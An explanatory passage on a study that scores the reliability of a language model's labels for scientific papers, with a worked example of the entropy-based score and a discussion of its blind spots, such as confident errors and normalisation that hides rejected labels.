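Among hypothesis papers, labels that changed were often more accurate afterwards than labels that stayed the same. This would happen if a model labeled most papers as new findings by default, because a hypothesis paper that kept that label would still be mislabeled.

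To score individual labels, Li asked the model about each one separately, for instance "Is the main contribution of this paper 'Technical Advance'?" He took the three probabilities of "yes" and scaled them to add up to 1. The reliability score measures how far the result is from an even split:

R = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1/k))

Here pᵢ is the scaled probability of label i and k is the number of labels. With three labels, R is 0 when the probability is split evenly and ln 3, or about 1.10, when one label has all of it. Li calls a score of 0.7 or more high, 0.36 to 0.7 moderate, and anything lower unreliable.

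One of the papers modelled predators and their prey. The largest model gave it 0.498 for a new finding, 0.384 for a technical advance and 0.117 for an interesting hypothesis. Multiplying each probability by 3, which is the same as dividing it by 1/3, gives

R = 0.498 × ln 1.494 + 0.384 × ln 1.152 + 0.117 × ln 0.351

= 0.200 + 0.054 − 0.122 = 0.13

The experts had also labelled the paper a new finding, so the model's first choice was correct despite its low score. Li considers such cases correct but unreliable. But a paper reporting findings from a new kind of simulation could make a careful person hesitate too, so a low score may reflect a difficult choice that the model handled well.

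According to Li's abstract, about half of the correct labels in rare categories were unreliable, but his tables don't separate correct labels from wrong ones. Among all hypothesis papers, 60% of the smallest model's scores were unreliable, compared with 13% and 16% for the larger models. Technical advances were also rare, but only 15% of their scores were unreliable overall, compared with 20% for new findings.

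These comparisons depend heavily on the cutoff. Only 4% of the largest model's scores for technical advances were at or below the cutoff of 0.36, but their median was 0.42. Raising the cutoff to 0.42 would have classified about half of them as unreliable.

The score also can't detect a confident and stable error. If a model gives a hypothesis paper 0.90 for the label "new finding" and 0.05 for each other label, R is 0.70, which counts as high. R would be the same if the correct label had received the 0.90, because the formula doesn't use the experts' judgment.

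Scaling the probabilities also hides whether the model accepts or rejects the labels. Suppose its chances of answering "yes" to the three questions are 2%, 0.1% and 0.1%. It has rejected every label, but after scaling, the first has a probability of 0.91 and R is 0.73. If its chance of answering "yes" is 95% for each question, R is 0, just as it would be if it rejected all three equally.

R also does not measure effort. Li's models answered without written reasoning, and he did not test whether reasoning would have made their labels more stable. A label may change simply because the case is borderline. The score is still useful for deciding which labels an expert should check first. Li recommends that experts also check a random sample of the high-scoring labels, because confident errors would be among them.
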